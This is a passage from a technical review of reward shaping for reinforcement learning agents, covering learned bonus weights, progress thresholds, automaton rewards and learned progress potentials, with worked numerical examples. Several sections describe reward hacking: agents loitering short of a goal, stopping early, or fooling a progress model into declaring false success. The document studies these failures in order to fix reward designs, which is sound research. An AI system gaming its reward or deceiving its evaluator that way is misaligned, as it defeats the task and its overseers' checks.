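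The upper level also favors a low discount factor. If an agent does well while giving little weight to future rewards, its rewards must promptly indicate which actions are good. Without this preference, a solution that ignores the bonus could score just as well.

BARFI works out how the weights affect the policy from the fact that, once training has settled, no small change to the policy improves its return on r′. If the weights change slightly, the policy has to shift to a new point where this is true again. The direction of that shift can be calculated using a matrix of second derivatives, but the matrix is too large to store for a big network, so BARFI approximates its effect.

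Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on another pole-balancing task, where scores go up to 500, and on Mountain Car, where the best score is close to 1. In the pole task, the bonus rewarded either the actions of a good policy or those of a very poor one. In Mountain Car, it rewarded either a known good strategy or high speed, which only partly matches the goal.

| Method | Pole, helpful bonus | Pole, harmful bonus | Mountain Car, good strategy | Mountain Car, high speed |
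|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple addition | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Difference of bonuses | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI was slightly worse than simple addition when the bonus was good and far better when it was bad. The last row is weak evidence against potential-based shaping because the bonus in the pole task depended on the agent's action, and the reward was γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a). Unless the agent adds such a potential back before it compares actions, shaping steers it away from the actions that the bonus recommends. This could explain why the helpful bonus failed and the harmful one led to a perfect score.

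Gupta and colleagues raise another objection that does apply to ordinary potentials. They prove that for a standard policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy in the direction that raises its expected return, potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. Learned weights can change the average update, but they don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

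In a small grid, the researchers gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 50 for every entry into the centre square. The bonus was meant to mark progress, but it also rewarded the agent for cycling through the centre. BARFI learned a factor that turned the bonus into a penalty. In a test with a simulated running robot, the researchers quadrupled the penalty for effort. Agents with fixed rewards then failed to learn, while agents with BARFI still made progress.

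### What learned weights depend on

The upper level compares weights only by the task reward they produce. If the agent never reaches the goal, every choice of weights earns nothing, so there is no basis for choosing among them. This problem hardly arises in the pole task of Hu and colleagues, because a falling pole produces a task reward in nearly every early episode. BARFI begins with a warm-up period in which the agent trains on the plain sum of task reward and bonus, so a misleading bonus has its full effect at first. If the task reward is faulty, as in the boat race, better weights may only help the agent exploit it sooner.

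*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which avoids the second derivatives that BARFI needs, lists reward shaping as an application, but reward shaping can violate a condition the method requires. Each choice of weights must lead to a single best policy at the lower level, or all the best policies must earn the same task reward. Suppose that with some weight, finishing the corridor and standing in cell 3 give equal returns on r′. Finishing earns the task reward and standing in cell 3 earns none, so the weight has no definite score. A slightly different weight could switch the agent from one policy to the other.

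Researchers have since changed how the upper level chooses. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects the reward by a separate validation score, so the resulting policy must generalise, not just do well in training. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) uses a language model to choose the weights for a team of agents in a foraging game. The model can emphasise exploring and approaching targets early in training, then shift the weight to collecting them and dividing up the work.

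*LLM-ALSO* places its weights inside the potential, which has six components that each measure a different kind of progress. The weights can't be negative, and the program normalises them. For any fixed set of weights, the usual guarantee for potential-based shaping can apply, unlike for the weights in Hu and colleagues' method or BARFI. But each time the language model revises the weights, the potential changes and the program has to handle old rewards correctly. The researchers turn shaping off during evaluation and report only the original task reward, so a better score can't come from the bonus.

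## What do thresholds do to the reward near the goal?

A threshold raises the reward once progress passes a set level, which gives the agent more reason to complete the last part of a task. But if the agent receives the higher reward on every step past the threshold, it may earn more reward by waiting just short of the goal than by finishing. A designer can avoid this by building the threshold into a potential, so that the agent gains reward for passing the level and loses it for dropping back below. In tasks with several stages, the designer can set the reward or the threshold separately for each stage.

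### Why designers raise the reward late in a task

The end of a task is often the hardest part to learn because an agent rarely reaches it early in training. The last steps may also need the most precision, as when a robot pushes a peg into a hole. *Reward-Zero*, by Zhang and colleagues, adds that rewards for changes in progress can shrink near the goal, which makes a robot's final movements sluggish. The method includes a bonus that starts late so that it hardly affects early exploration.

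The bonus can start abruptly or smoothly. Suppose it is at most 0.5 per step, with a threshold of τ = 0.7. The abrupt version is 0 below the threshold and 0.5 from there on. The smooth version is 0.5 · σ(s), where σ is the sigmoid with steepness k = 10. In the corridor they compare as follows:

| Cell | Progress | Abrupt bonus | Smooth bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.06 |
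| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 4 (goal) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

The abrupt bonus gives the agent no sign that cell 2 is better than cell 1, or that the goal is better than cell 3. It is also more sensitive to errors in the progress estimate than the smooth bonus is. If the estimate wavers between 0.69 and 0.71 while the agent stands still, the abrupt bonus jumps between 0 and 0.5, but the smooth one moves only between about 0.24 and 0.26. A steeper sigmoid behaves more like the abrupt bonus. With k = 100, the same errors would move the smooth bonus between about 0.13 and 0.37.

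Zhang and colleagues also prefer the sigmoid because it is differentiable, which they consider essential for stable training. This argument is weaker, because their training algorithm, PPO, differentiates the agent's policy but not the reward. A smooth reward may still help, since a neural network can predict it more easily.

### How Reward-Zero measures progress

The pretrained network in *Reward-Zero* is CLIP, which produces similar lists of numbers for images and sentences with similar meanings. The program compares the current camera image not only with the sentence that describes the finished task, but also with the first image of the episode:

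P(s) = 0.7 · sim(image, sentence) − 0.3 · sim(image, first image)

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. The second term rewards the robot for making the scene look different from how it started.

To test this estimate, Zhang and colleagues took images from six successful runs of five simulated tasks, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The estimate rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one image to the next, and between the first and last images in all six runs, but it rose at every step in only two runs. They also tested an alternative in which a vision-language model describes each image and the description is compared with the goal. The two best versions each got 12 of the 18 steps right. A difference of one step doesn't show that CLIP is more accurate, but CLIP is about 400 times faster, taking 5 milliseconds per image instead of 2 seconds.

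CLIP did best when the scene changed a lot, as when a drawer opened. The peg in the insertion task was only about seven pixels long in the image that CLIP received, so its last movements hardly affected the estimate. A reward based on that estimate would therefore give little guidance in the last stretch.

The test images also came only from successful runs in the forward direction. Zhang and colleagues' estimate treats backward steps differently from forward ones, which they accept because, they say, episodes always progress forward. Their recordings do, but a robot that is still learning often moves away from the goal, drops things or stands still.

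In the training experiments, all in simulation, Zhang and colleagues added *Reward-Zero* to each task's hand-written rewards. Their main example is a four-legged robot that walks to a target. With *Reward-Zero*, it reached higher success rates over 2 million training steps than with the hand-written reward alone. They plot these results but give no final success rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

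The published settings also leave some doubt about how much the sigmoid contributed. With the CLIP formula, P(s) can exceed 0.7 only if the current image has a negative similarity with the first one. CLIP similarities between an image and a matching sentence are usually around 0.3. At that value, if the current image has a similarity of 0.8 with the first one, P(s) is −0.03 and the bonus is about 0.0003 per step. The sigmoid would then have almost no effect unless the program rescales P(s) first, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe any rescaling.

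### Does it pay to stop at 90%?

Suppose that progress does run from 0 to 1 and that the estimate is accurate. With the default settings and the change in progress as the base reward, *Reward-Zero* gives

r′ = P(s′) − P(s) + 0.5 · σ(s′) · (1 + ΔP)

where ΔP is the new progress on this step, or zero if there was none. A robot that stands still at P = 0.9 gets no reward for new progress, but it still receives a bonus of 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 on every step. With γ = 0.99, that adds up to 44.

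If the robot finishes and the episode ends, it gets 0.1 for the change in progress, a last bonus of 0.5 × 0.95 × 1.1 = 0.52, and the task reward. With a task reward of 1, the total is 1.62, so the robot gets more reward by standing still. Finishing is the better choice only if the task reward exceeds about 43.4.

The multiplier for new progress, 1 + ΔP, is meant to keep the robot moving, but it is too weak. It raises the bonus by 10% if progress increases by 0.1 in a single step, and by only 0.5% if progress increases by 0.005. Most of the bonus depends on where the robot is, so the robot receives nearly the same amount whether or not it advances.

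The result is different if the episode continues after success. Standing at the goal then earns a bonus of 0.48 per step, or about 48 in total, so the robot does best to go there and stay. Whether loitering could appear in the experiments therefore depends on whether episodes ended when the robot succeeded.

Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for a widely used reinforcement learning library, distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. At a true terminal state, the training program counts no further reward. If a time limit cuts the episode short, the program adds an estimate of the reward the agent could still have collected. The agent therefore gives up future bonuses by finishing only if the finish is a terminal state.

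The test episodes in Zhang and colleagues' experiments almost certainly continued after success. They report both whether the robot succeeded at any point and whether it was in a successful state on the last step. According to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*, the simulator records the second figure only if success doesn't end the episode. ManiSkill's *Setup* recommends this setting for all evaluations.

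A robot learns to loiter during training, however, and Zhang and colleagues don't state whether training episodes ended on success. *RL Robotics Speedrun* (Tao, 2024) provides code that uses the same simulator and training algorithm. Its training episodes end on success by default, but the program adds the estimated value of the final state after every ending, as if the episode had continued. The robot therefore gives up no future reward by finishing. The estimate may be rough, because the robot never acts from a finished state during training, so the network has to infer the value from similar states.

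The walking task itself gives another clue. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.quadruped.quadruped_reach*, the hand-written reward on each step is

1 + 2 · (1 − tanh d)

minus penalties for movements such as bouncing, where d is the distance to the target in metres. The robot succeeds if it comes within 0.35 metres without falling, and there is no extra reward for success. Ignoring penalties, it gets about 2.24 per step for standing 0.4 metres away and about 2.33 for stepping inside the circle. If success ended the rewards, the robot should stop outside the circle even without *Reward-Zero*. The simulator's designers seem to have written this reward for episodes that continue, or for training code like Tao's.

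The lack of reported loitering is therefore weak evidence that *Reward-Zero* is safe, because the robots may have had no reason to loiter. The bonuses may also have been smaller than the default settings suggest. In an experiment on bonus size, Zhang and colleagues give their default weight as 0.1 instead of 0.5, and in another experiment they compute the reward only every 25 steps. If the robot receives the bonus only on those steps, standing at 0.9 with a weight of 0.1 is worth about 0.4 in total, so a task reward of 1 is enough to make finishing better. It would not be enough if a designer used the formula in a task that ends on success, with a weight of 0.5 and a bonus on every step.

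### Putting the sigmoid inside the potential

The designer can keep the emphasis on late progress without paying the robot to stand still. Instead of giving the sigmoid as a bonus on every step, the designer uses it as a potential,

Φ(s) = 0.5 · σ(s)

with Φ = 0 wherever an episode ends. Potential-based shaping with this Φ leaves the best policy unchanged. For a robot at P = 0.9 with a task reward of 1, the returns are:

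| Behaviour | *Reward-Zero* formula | Sigmoid in the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still forever | 44.0 | −0.44 |
| Finish, ending the episode | 1.62 | 0.56 |

The robot now loses 0.0044 for every step it stands still. Finishing is better by 1, exactly the task reward.

Late progress still earns much more than early progress. A step from 0.6 to 0.7 raises σ from 0.269 to 0.5, while a step from 0.2 to 0.3 raises it from 0.007 to 0.018. The first increase is about twenty times as large.

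An abrupt threshold also works inside a potential. The robot then gets a milestone bonus of nearly 0.5 for crossing the threshold and loses 0.5 for crossing back. If the progress estimate wavers around the threshold, these rewards largely cancel out, but they make learning noisier.

The change of form also affects where the designer should put the threshold. When the sigmoid is a bonus on every step, the reward depends on its height, which is greatest at the goal, but when it is a potential, the reward depends on its slope, which is greatest at τ. With τ = 0.7, a step from 0.9 to 0.95 raises σ by 0.04. With τ = 0.95, the same step raises it by 0.12, so a designer who wants to reward progress most strongly near the goal should choose a threshold close to 1.

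Discounting makes this more important for robots that advance in small steps, because the gain from each step has to outweigh a slight loss of potential. With τ = 0.7, k = 10 and γ = 0.99, a step has to increase progress by about 0.002 to earn a positive shaping reward at P = 0.7, but by about 0.009 at P = 0.9. A robot that gains 0.005 per step would receive positive rewards around the threshold and small negative ones near the goal, where the designer most wanted to encourage it.

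### Raising the reward where the agent gets stuck

A designer who doesn't know which part of a task will be hard can wait to see where the agent stops. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a description of the task in a formal logic. A program turns it into an *automaton*, a diagram whose states are stages of the task and whose arrows are events such as picking up a flag. Each state has a distance to completion, and the agent gets a reward when an event reduces that distance. The agent gets nothing for an event if the automaton could later return to the earlier state, so it can't earn rewards by going in circles.

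In their example, a robot on a grid has 25 steps to collect a blue flag and an orange flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. The distance is 2 at the start and 1 after the first flag, so each flag is worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the robot can choose between these plans:

- It can collect the blue flag on step 10 and run out of time before it reaches the orange one, for a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.
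- It can collect the orange flag on step 16 and the blue one on step 20, for a return of 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.34.

The robot gets nothing for waiting, but the best policy under this reward still leaves the task half done because discounting makes one early flag worth more than two late ones.

After a set number of episodes, the program checks how often the robot completes the task. If the success rate is too low, the program adds a number θ to the distance of every automaton state that is at least as far from completion as the closest state the robot has reached. With θ = 100, the distance rises from 2 to 102 at the start and from 1 to 101 after one flag, and stays at 0 for the completed task. The first flag is still worth 1, but the second is now worth 101. The half-finished plan still returns 0.39, while the complete one returns 13.85.

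Kwon and colleagues also tried a penalty for each step on which the automaton stays in the same state. Before any update, walking straight onto the yellow flag then gave the highest return of the plans they compared, because it ended the episode and stopped the penalties. They therefore divide the penalty's weight by θ at each update. After one update, completing the task gave the highest return here too.

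They prove that after some number of updates, some optimal policy gets as far through the task as any policy can. However, a policy counts as reaching a stage if it has any chance of doing so. In an environment with randomness, this optimal policy may therefore rarely finish the task, even if another policy finishes more reliably.

In four simulated environments, including a taxi service and a running robot, the method generally learned faster than earlier automaton-based methods with potential-based shaping. In most environments without randomness, it completed the task every time. In an office with noisy movement, two of the earlier methods did better. Kwon and colleagues suggest that their agent settled on fetching coffee from the nearest place, which made the rest of its route longer.

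Kwon and colleagues' method had its largest advantage in tasks that were impossible to complete, such as delivering coffee to a blocked office. They measured performance by the number of subtasks completed. The earlier methods learned little, which follows from the guarantee for potential-based shaping. If the task reward is zero without completion and completion is impossible, all policies are equally good, and shaping keeps them equally good. A designer who values partial completion has to include it in the task reward, as Kwon and colleagues in effect do.

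### Learning a reward for each stage

An older method learns the reward within each stage from experience. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, use simple checks, such as whether a robot has grasped a door handle, to determine the current stage k. The reward for reaching state s′ is

k + ⅓ · tanh(D(s′))

where D is the output of a network trained for that stage. The network learns to tell runs that got past the stage from runs that didn't, so it gives higher scores to states that tend to lead onward. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the reward in stage 1 is between 0.67 and 1.33, and the reward in stage 2 is between 1.67 and 2.33. Every state in a later stage is therefore worth more than any state in an earlier one.

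The researchers trained these rewards on some objects and reused them to train new agents on others. For picking up and placing objects, they trained the reward on 74 objects and tested it on 1,600. The learned rewards worked about as well as hand-written ones for this task and for turning on taps, but not for opening cabinet doors. The hand-written reward for the doors took over 100 lines of code, while the learned one needed two checks.

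The number of stages mattered more than the exact thresholds between them. On the picking task, agents learned more slowly with two stages than with three, and failed with one. Increasing the maximum distance at which an object counted as "placed" from 2.5 to 5 or 10 centimetres made little difference.

Mu and colleagues reason that agents will always aim for the finished state because it has the highest reward. As with *Reward-Zero*, this is only true if finishing doesn't cut off future rewards. If the episode ends on completion, finishing gives a reward of 3 once, while an agent that stays near the end of stage 2 could collect about 2.33 per step, or a discounted total of about 233 at γ = 0.99. A designer could remove this incentive to stall by using the learned score as a potential.

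### Setting a separate threshold for each stage

Thresholds can also decide which recorded actions a robot should learn from. *ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains robots by imitation, so the robot copies selected actions rather than trying to collect a reward. To estimate progress throughout each recording, one copy of a vision-language model proposes a timeline of events, and another checks it against the video before assigning progress values. The system then divides the recording into short chunks of actions and measures how much progress each chunk made.

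A single threshold for all chunks would favour stages in which progress rises quickly. If carrying a screwdriver to a screw adds 0.05 per chunk and lining it up adds 0.01, a threshold of 0.03 would discard every example of the second stage. Hu and colleagues therefore divide the progress scale from 0 to 1 into eight equal bins and keep the top 30% of chunks in each. Chunks from slow but necessary stages are then compared only with others at a similar level of progress.

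They tested this on a robot that fastens three screws on the back of a washing machine, in a replica of a factory line. All versions learned from 2,574 human demonstrations, and some also used the robot's own earlier attempts, which included many mistakes:

| Training data | Success in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations and all earlier attempts | 50.5% |
| Demonstrations only | 58.0% |
| Demonstrations and selected chunks | 72.0% |
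| The same, with three example images to guide the estimates | 81.5% |

Selection mattered, since adding all the attempts made the robot worse. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the separate thresholds, because Hu and colleagues didn't compare them with a single threshold on this task. They also trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

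In simulation, the simplest rule, which keeps any chunk with positive progress, raised success from 44.2% without selection to 57.9%. With two other progress models, the same rule lowered success to 38.6% and 41.5%. Their estimates moved in coarse steps or repeated the same value, so most chunks appeared to make no progress and over 86% of the data was discarded. Even a threshold of zero can discard useful actions if the progress estimate is too coarse to register them.

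## Can a learned estimate of progress serve as the potential?

Even an inaccurate learned estimate of progress can serve as the potential if the training program meets two conditions. When the agent leaves a state, the program must subtract the same number it added when the agent arrived, and it must set the potential to zero when an episode ends. Several recent systems don't meet one of these conditions. Others also use the estimate to decide whether the agent has finished, so the estimate's errors become part of the task reward, and shaping can't correct them.

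### How models learn to judge progress

The simplest progress models need no training of their own. One example in the survey by Zhang and colleagues is TOPReward, whose score is the probability that a pretrained vision-language model answers "true" when asked whether the task is complete. Such a score may rise as the task progresses, but a score of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean that the task is 60% done.

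Many other models learn from recordings of successful work, with elapsed time as the progress label. If a robot spends half of a recording looking for a screw, the search counts as half of the task. Some researchers therefore ask people to mark when each subtask ends, and a program fills in the labels between those marks.

A model trained only on successes may learn to estimate how much time has passed instead of how much of the task the robot has completed. To prevent this, researchers create artificial failures by cutting recordings short, playing them backwards or pairing them with the wrong instructions. These are easy to make, but they can differ from real failures. For example, a cup slipping out of a gripper doesn't look like a successful grasp played backwards.

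Newer systems train a vision-language model to answer questions about progress directly. *ProcVLM* (2026) describes Robometer as learning from progress and success labels for single frames and from comparisons between whole recordings. ReWiND predicts progress from the video up to the current moment, according to *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026).

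The earlier video matters in repetitive tasks because different stages can look alike. When a robot puts four cups away, picking up the second looks much like picking up the third. An estimate that depends on history can still serve as a potential, because it has one value at each moment and the sum along a run still telescopes. But the state must then include the history. An agent that sees only the current image can't predict its shaping rewards exactly, so they appear partly random to it.

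Researchers often test a progress model by checking whether its scores put the frames of a successful recording in order. A model that only estimates elapsed time would pass this test. Zhang and colleagues argue that tests must also include failures, pauses, reversals and recoveries. They add that better robot performance doesn't prove that a reward measures progress faithfully.

### How Robo-Dopamine estimates progress

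*Robo-Dopamine* trained a vision-language model on about 3,400 hours of video from real robots, simulations and people working with their hands. People marked the frames that separate the subtasks, and each subtask counted for an equal share of the progress, however long it took. In a task with four subtasks, each is worth 0.25. Within a subtask, progress rises evenly with time.

The model takes images of two moments from several cameras, along with images of the start and the finished task, and estimates the change in progress between the two moments as a percentage. A gain is measured relative to the distance remaining, and a loss relative to the distance covered. The training set contains 35 million such comparisons. Comparisons with a loss show two moments of a recording in reverse order. A small share show almost no change, which trains the model not to assign progress to a robot that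 is standing still. For a new task, the researchers fine-tune the model on a single human demonstration.

While the robot works, the program computes its progress in three ways:

- It adds the latest predicted change to the previous estimate. This picks up small movements, but errors accumulate.
- It compares the current images with the start, which gives a stable estimate early on.
- It compares them with the goal, which is most sensitive near the end.

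The final estimate is the average of three estimates. For example, if the previous estimate was 0.60 and the model predicts a gain of 10% of the remaining distance, the first estimate is 0.64. If the comparisons with the start and the goal give 0.70 and 0.66, the average is about 0.67.

An optional check makes the program more cautious in unfamiliar situations, where the comparisons with the start and the goal tend to disagree. If these comparisons give Φ_F and Φ_B, with mean M, the program computes a weight

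w = exp(−α · (|Φ_B − Φ_F| / M)²)

and updates its previous estimate by

new estimate = old estimate + (w/2) · (M − old estimate + latest predicted change)

In one simulated experiment α was 20. With the values above, w is about 0.93 and the estimate rises from 0.60 to about 0.66. If the comparisons gave 0.90 and 0.50 instead, w would be about 0.001 and the estimate would stay at 0.60.

This check protects against errors only when they make the two comparisons disagree. Both comparisons come from the same network, so they may be wrong in the same way. The check can also hide a real setback. If the robot drops the block in a way that is unlike anything in the training data, the estimate may stay at its old level until the scene resembles the training data again.

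On held-out recordings from seven datasets, the progress estimates of *Robo-Dopamine*'s largest model correlated with the true frame order at 0.94 to 0.96. Two earlier models scored 0.33 or less, but *Robo-Dopamine*'s model had trained on other recordings from the same datasets. A harder test used 180 recordings of real robots, divided equally among successes, partial successes and failures. The model classified 92.8% of them correctly. With a single camera, it classified 83.9% correctly, the same as GPT-5.

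### Results on real and simulated robots

The robots trained on a potential-based reward plus a success reward:

r′ = r_success + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the estimated progress, and r_success is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often the robots succeeded and, in brackets, how many attempts each method needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate.

| Method | Simulation, 10 tasks | Real robots, 8 tasks |
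|---|---|---|
| Imitating 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | 9.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, success reward only | 79.9% (560) | 68.0% (183) |
| *Robo-Dopamine* | 81.0% (395) | 95.2% (150) |

In simulation, shaping barely changed the final success rate but reduced the number of attempts needed by about 30%. This fits the theory, since shaping should speed up learning without changing the best policy. On real robots, shaping also made the final success rate much higher, probably because training stopped while the robots with only a success reward still had much to learn. Imitation alone rarely led to success on the real tasks, so there were few early successes to learn from. The real robots trained for about an hour, and a person stepped in to correct unsafe actions.

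On three of the real tasks, the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. The full method succeeded in 85.0% of trials. Using only one of the three progress estimates lowered this to between 62.5% and 70.0%, and leaving out the demonstration of the new task lowered it to 63.2%. The accuracy of the progress estimate evidently mattered, even though the theorem on potentials doesn't require it. Removing the potential-based form of the reward caused the largest drop, to 41.3%. The researchers report that robots trained this way stopped at "good-enough" states.

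### Does paying for the plain change make robots stop early?

The researchers blame the plain change in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for this behaviour. They show that over an endless run its discounted sum is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The robot therefore receives more reward the longer it stays in states with high progress. The paper concludes that the robot will settle in such a state instead of completing the task.

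The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The finished state has the highest progress, so the formula also favours finishing. Suppose a robot is at 0.9 progress and its next move is certain to complete the task. If the reward is the plain change in progress, the robot gets 0.1 plus any success reward for finishing, even if that ends the episode, and nothing for standing still.

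Risk can reverse this. Suppose the last move succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses all progress for good, as when a part falls off the table. With a success reward of 1, the plain change gives the attempt a value of

0.4 × (0.1 + 1) + 0.6 × (−0.9) = −0.10

Standing still has a value of 0, so the robot stays where it is. The task reward alone would favour trying, because a 40% chance of success is better than none. Potential-based shaping keeps that preference, provided the potential is zero at the end:

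| Reward | Try the last move | Stay at 0.9 forever |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0.40 | 0 |
| Success reward and plain change | −0.10 | 0 |
| Plain change only | −0.50 | 0 |
| Success reward and potential-based shaping | −0.50 | −0.90 |

With potential-based shaping, the robot loses the 0.9 whether or not it tries, so it can't protect that reward by not trying. Trying is better by 0.40, the same margin as with the success reward alone.

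The success reward also greatly affects when the robot should try. With the plain change and a success reward, it should try if its chance of success is above 45%, but without the success reward, it should try only above 90%. *Robo-Dopamine* doesn't specify whether the robots in the 41.3% test still received the success reward, and its formula for the plain change doesn't include one. If they didn't receive it, the drop of 43.7 percentage points combines the effects of switching to the plain change and removing the success reward. Testing the plain change with the success reward would separate the two effects.

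The argument also depends on how much reward a failure loses. If the robot falls back from 0.9 to 0.5 but returns to 0.9 ten steps later, it loses 0.4 and then regains 0.4, which is worth about 0.36 after discounting at γ = 0.99. The net loss is only about 0.04, so rewarding the plain change in progress gives the robot little reason to stop trying. A robot in *Robo-Dopamine* recovered from this kind of setback. A person moved the target board during an insertion, the robot missed, and the progress estimate dropped sharply. The robot then realigned the block and completed the task.

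### What happens to the potential when time runs out

*Robo-Dopamine*'s own reward could bring some of the early stopping back. The researchers' proof assumes endless runs, and their formula doesn't set the potential to zero when an episode ends. Suppose the robot at 0.9 has ten steps left, and the training program treats the time limit as a true end. If the robot waits, it keeps most of its potential and loses only 0.9 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 0.09. Trying the risky move has a value of

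0.4 × (1 + 0.99 − 0.9) + 0.6 × (−0.9) ≈ −0.10

so waiting is slightly better. With more than about 12 steps left, trying would be better.

*Event2Reward* avoids this problem at true endings by assigning them a potential of zero. *AtomicRL* (2026), a training method for long robot tasks, omits the shaping reward on the last step, including when time runs out. Grześ showed that this leaves the potential of the state before the end uncancelled, so a waiting robot would still keep its 0.9. *AtomicRL* also changes the weight of the shaping reward gradually during training. If the weight falls to zero, so does the incentive to wait.

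### When the same model declares success

To let robots train without constant supervision, *Robo-Dopamine* awards the success reward automatically when its progress estimate reaches 0.95. Potential-based shaping is therefore guaranteed to preserve only the best policy for raising that estimate to at least 0.95, which may differ from the best policy for completing the task.

Suppose a robot has to push a block onto four pegs. The insertion takes ten steps, but after five steps the robot can hold the block at an angle that hides the gap from every camera, and the model's progress estimate is 0.96. If the episode ends when the program registers success, the false success has a discounted return of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, and the real one 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. If the potential is zero at the end, shaping subtracts the same amount from both, so the false success still has the higher return. Attempts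 at a real insertion can also fail, which lowers their expected return further.

If a sensor in the board determined when the block was in place, the same misreading would be much less serious. The robot would receive shaping rewards for moving to the deceptive position, then lose them by staying or leaving. It might waste time there during training, but the best policy would still be to insert the block.

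The test that gave 92.8% accuracy used a different rule from the automatic check, so it doesn't show how often the check is wrong. The test counted a recording as a success if its final estimate was above 0.8 and its average over the last third was above 0.6. Training also drives robots towards whatever the model scores highly, so errors may be more common there than in a fixed set of recordings. If people scored the final trials independently of the model, the 95.2% success rate suggests that the robots seldom learned to exploit such errors in about an hour of practice, though longer training would give them more opportunity.

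This shared role also makes the results obtained without a demonstration of the new task harder to interpret. A less accurate model gives worse guidance and also awards the success reward at the wrong times, so either problem could have caused the fall from 85.0% to 63.2%.

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) gives the model information about earlier moments and trains it to handle unfamiliar states. *RoboStep* (2026) replaces the single progress number with a list of steps. One vision-language model writes a reward for each step, and another checks camera images before the robot can move on and collect a one-time bonus. This separates the reward within a step from the decision that the step is complete, but the robot could still gain reward by fooling the second model.

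### Progress functions written as code

When a program can read the positions of objects directly, a language model can write the potential as code. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to divide a robot task into subtasks and write a function that measures progress in each. The potential is the number of completed subtasks plus the progress in the current one. The success bonus depends on a separate condition, so a mistake in the progress function doesn't change what counts as success.

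The researchers tested this on simulated tasks such as closing drawers and lifting objects, with five runs per method. Their robots learned faster on nearly all tasks than robots trained with earlier language-model methods, and generally outperformed those trained with expert-written rewards. On two difficult tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, their robots succeeded almost every time, while the other methods had success rates below 15%. The researchers' robots also received a description of the current subtask, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

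In another test, the researchers used the level of progress itself as the reward. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the reward per episode kept rising. This pattern is a clear sign of reward hacking and is consistent with the agent loitering.

A progress function that the paper prints as an example shows how badly this can go wrong. GPT-4o wrote it for picking up an object and placing it at a goal, and it contains three serious mistakes:

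- While the gripper approaches the object, the code recomputes the "initial" distance from the gripper's current position. Progress stays at zero until the object moves.
- For carrying the object, the code divides the distance to the goal by the distance from the start. If the object is 1 cm from its start and 30 cm from the goal, progress in this subtask is 1 − 30/1 = −29, and the total is −27.
- The total can approach 3 just before the object reaches the goal, but falls to 1 when the task is complete.

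If the robot received this number as its reward on every step, it would earn more by holding the object just short of the goal than by finishing. Used as a potential, the function would heavily penalize lifting the object, then offset that penalty with added reward as the object moved to the goal. That would make learning harder but leave the best policy unchanged, as long as the potential stays within fixed bounds and is zero at the end.

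Zhang, Gao and colleagues claim that their reward always preserves the best policy. Their proof covers tasks that never end, but they don't set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Under the potential function printed in their paper, a robot holding the object at a potential of 2.9 when time ran out would keep more potential than one that had finished the task at a potential of 1. If the training program treated the time limit as a true end of the episode, a small success bonus might not make up the difference.

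### Scores from a language model at every step

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba propose asking a language model to score the agent's progress at every step (*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, 2026). The model first divides the task into subgoals, then rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to the current one. They argue that using this score as a potential preserves the best policies, no matter how wrong the scores are.

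Their algorithm breaks this guarantee whenever the subgoal changes. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and then open a door. When it picks up the key, its score is 1, and the algorithm adds 0.99 × 1. The subgoal then changes to opening the door, where the agent's score is only 0.2, so the next step subtracts only 0.2. The agent keeps almost 0.8. The algorithm should add the score for the new subgoal when the agent arrives, so that it later subtracts the same score.

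The agent can therefore keep a bonus for each subgoal it completes, whether or not the subgoal helps with the task. In a test on 20 small grid-world tasks, the planner's plans contained an average of 5.3 subgoals with no match in a plan written by people. If the agent were ten steps from a task reward of 1, a five-step detour to complete such a subgoal would reduce that reward by only about 0.04, so the detour would be well worth making if it left the agent with a bonus near 0.8.

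Hounwanou and colleagues tested their claim on a problem with three states and γ = 0.9, and the best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried. The problem has no changing subgoals, so the test couldn't reveal this error. The program also evidently left the final potential in place instead of setting it to zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return fell from 0.90 to 0.71, but it would have fallen to −0.10 if the final potential had been zero.

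This did no harm in their four examples, but it can. In their problem, an agent can finish in two steps or go back and forth forever, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step back. If the potential were −2 at the end and 0 elsewhere, finishing would have a return of 0.9 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.72 and going back and forth about −0.47, so the best policy would be never to finish.

The researchers also trained agents to fetch a key and open a door, but they switched off the shaping reward because running the language model at every step would have taken weeks on their computer. Agents with a language-model planner succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for agents without one. The program that checked for completed subgoals didn't recognise the planner's wording, so no agent advanced to a second subgoal. These results therefore can't show whether the proposed potential helps.

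### Milestones for language-model agents

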